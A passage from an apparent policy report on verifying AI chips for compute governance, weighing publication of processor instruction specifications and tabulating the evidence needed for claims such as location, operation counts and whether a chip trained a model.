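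The work required is hard to estimate. Arm ran billions of test instructions before it relied on its machine-readable manual, and a small company might struggle to do the same. Tools such as TensorLift could reduce the work by extracting a draft specification from the RTL, but they have been demonstrated only on open academic designs.

Publishing a list of undocumented maintenance instructions could weaken security by showing attackers where to look, and owners might be unable to fix a flaw in the silicon. But researchers found GhostWrite and many undocumented processor instructions without such a list, so secrecy offers little protection against skilled attackers. It also hinders the independent researchers who would report a flaw.

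A narrower rule seems easier to justify. Makers could publish the exact arithmetic of their matrix instructions and the number of operations in each, since outsiders have already recovered much of this for existing chips. They could show the remaining instructions confidentially to an approved laboratory. This would help auditors rerun work and define an operation counter, while giving competitors little they couldn't find out themselves. The rule would not satisfy a foreign government that distrusts both the maker and the laboratory. Under either rule, somebody would still have to test whether the chips follow the published specification.

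### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | What the specification contributes | Other evidence needed | How mature that evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than declared | Operations per instruction, number formats | Number of arithmetic units, top clock speed, speed tests | In use, but dependent on the maker's figures |
| It is the chip in the registry | Almost nothing, since different chips can give identical results | A secret key in the chip, or a site visit | Available now; weaker if the owner can attack the hardware |
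| It is in a permitted country | Almost nothing | A secret key and signal delays, or a site visit | Demonstrated on H100s, but not at scale |
| It did fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The number of operations in each instruction | Chip-hours for an upper limit; a signed counter for a total | Chip-hours usable now; signed counters years away |
| It ran the declared work | The exact result, if the arithmetic is fully defined | The program, its inputs, saved models, network recordings, a trusted cluster | Parts tested separately |
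| It did not train a model | Nothing, since training and inference use the same instructions | Power readings, network recordings, reruns | Experiments on single GPUs and simulated facilities |
| It leaks nothing | Nothing without a leakage contract | Proofs about the RTL, limits on the inspector's instruments | Proofs for small processors only |
| It hides nothing | A list of functions to compare with the design | RTL, layout, firmware source code, images of sampled chips | Tested on small or older chips |
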